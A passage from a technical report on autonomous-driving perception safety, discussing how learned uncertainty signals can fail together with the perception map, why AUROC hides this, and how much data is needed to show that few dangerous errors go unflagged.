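| simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

Every row used the same perception networks, learned sets, roads and weather. In the remaining 12 failures, the set missed the true state. The first controller apparently led the car into more situations where the set missed, as we would expect if the controller caused a shift. However, the numbers are small, and the controllers may also differ in how well they tolerate a wrong set.

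### When the warning fails along with the estimate

ATOM-CBF and the runtime correction both rely on a learned model to signal when the perception map is unreliable, and that model can fail on the same images as the map. Published evidence suggests that such failures are common. Miao and colleagues' sets missed the true state in 8.8% of test samples, and Yun and Azizan's distance margins were too small in 30% to 79% of time steps with unfamiliar obstacles. These figures come from the developers' own simulations and include harmless misses.

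The AUROC, a more common measure of such signals, does not reveal this problem because it is only the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. SCOD achieved an AUROC of 0.956 in the test with the small car, so it recognised unfamiliar scans well. However, its scores on them were only about 2.5 times as high as on familiar scans, and the errors had grown by a larger factor.

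The unfamiliar obstacles were also easy to recognize as unfamiliar, because they looked different from the training data. But on a clear image of two similar lane lines, five networks trained on the same data may all follow the same wrong line, and their close agreement produces a small margin.

For safety, the important figure is the share of dangerous errors that the signal misses. If a dangerous error occurs in one image in 100,000 and the signal misses 1% of them, one image in ten million contains a dangerous error without a warning. If the signal misses half, this rises to one image in 200,000. To show that the share is below 1%, an engineer needs about 300 independent dangerous errors, all of which triggered a warning, and collecting them takes about 30 million independent images. A simulator can produce dangerous errors much faster, but only the kinds the engineer has thought of.
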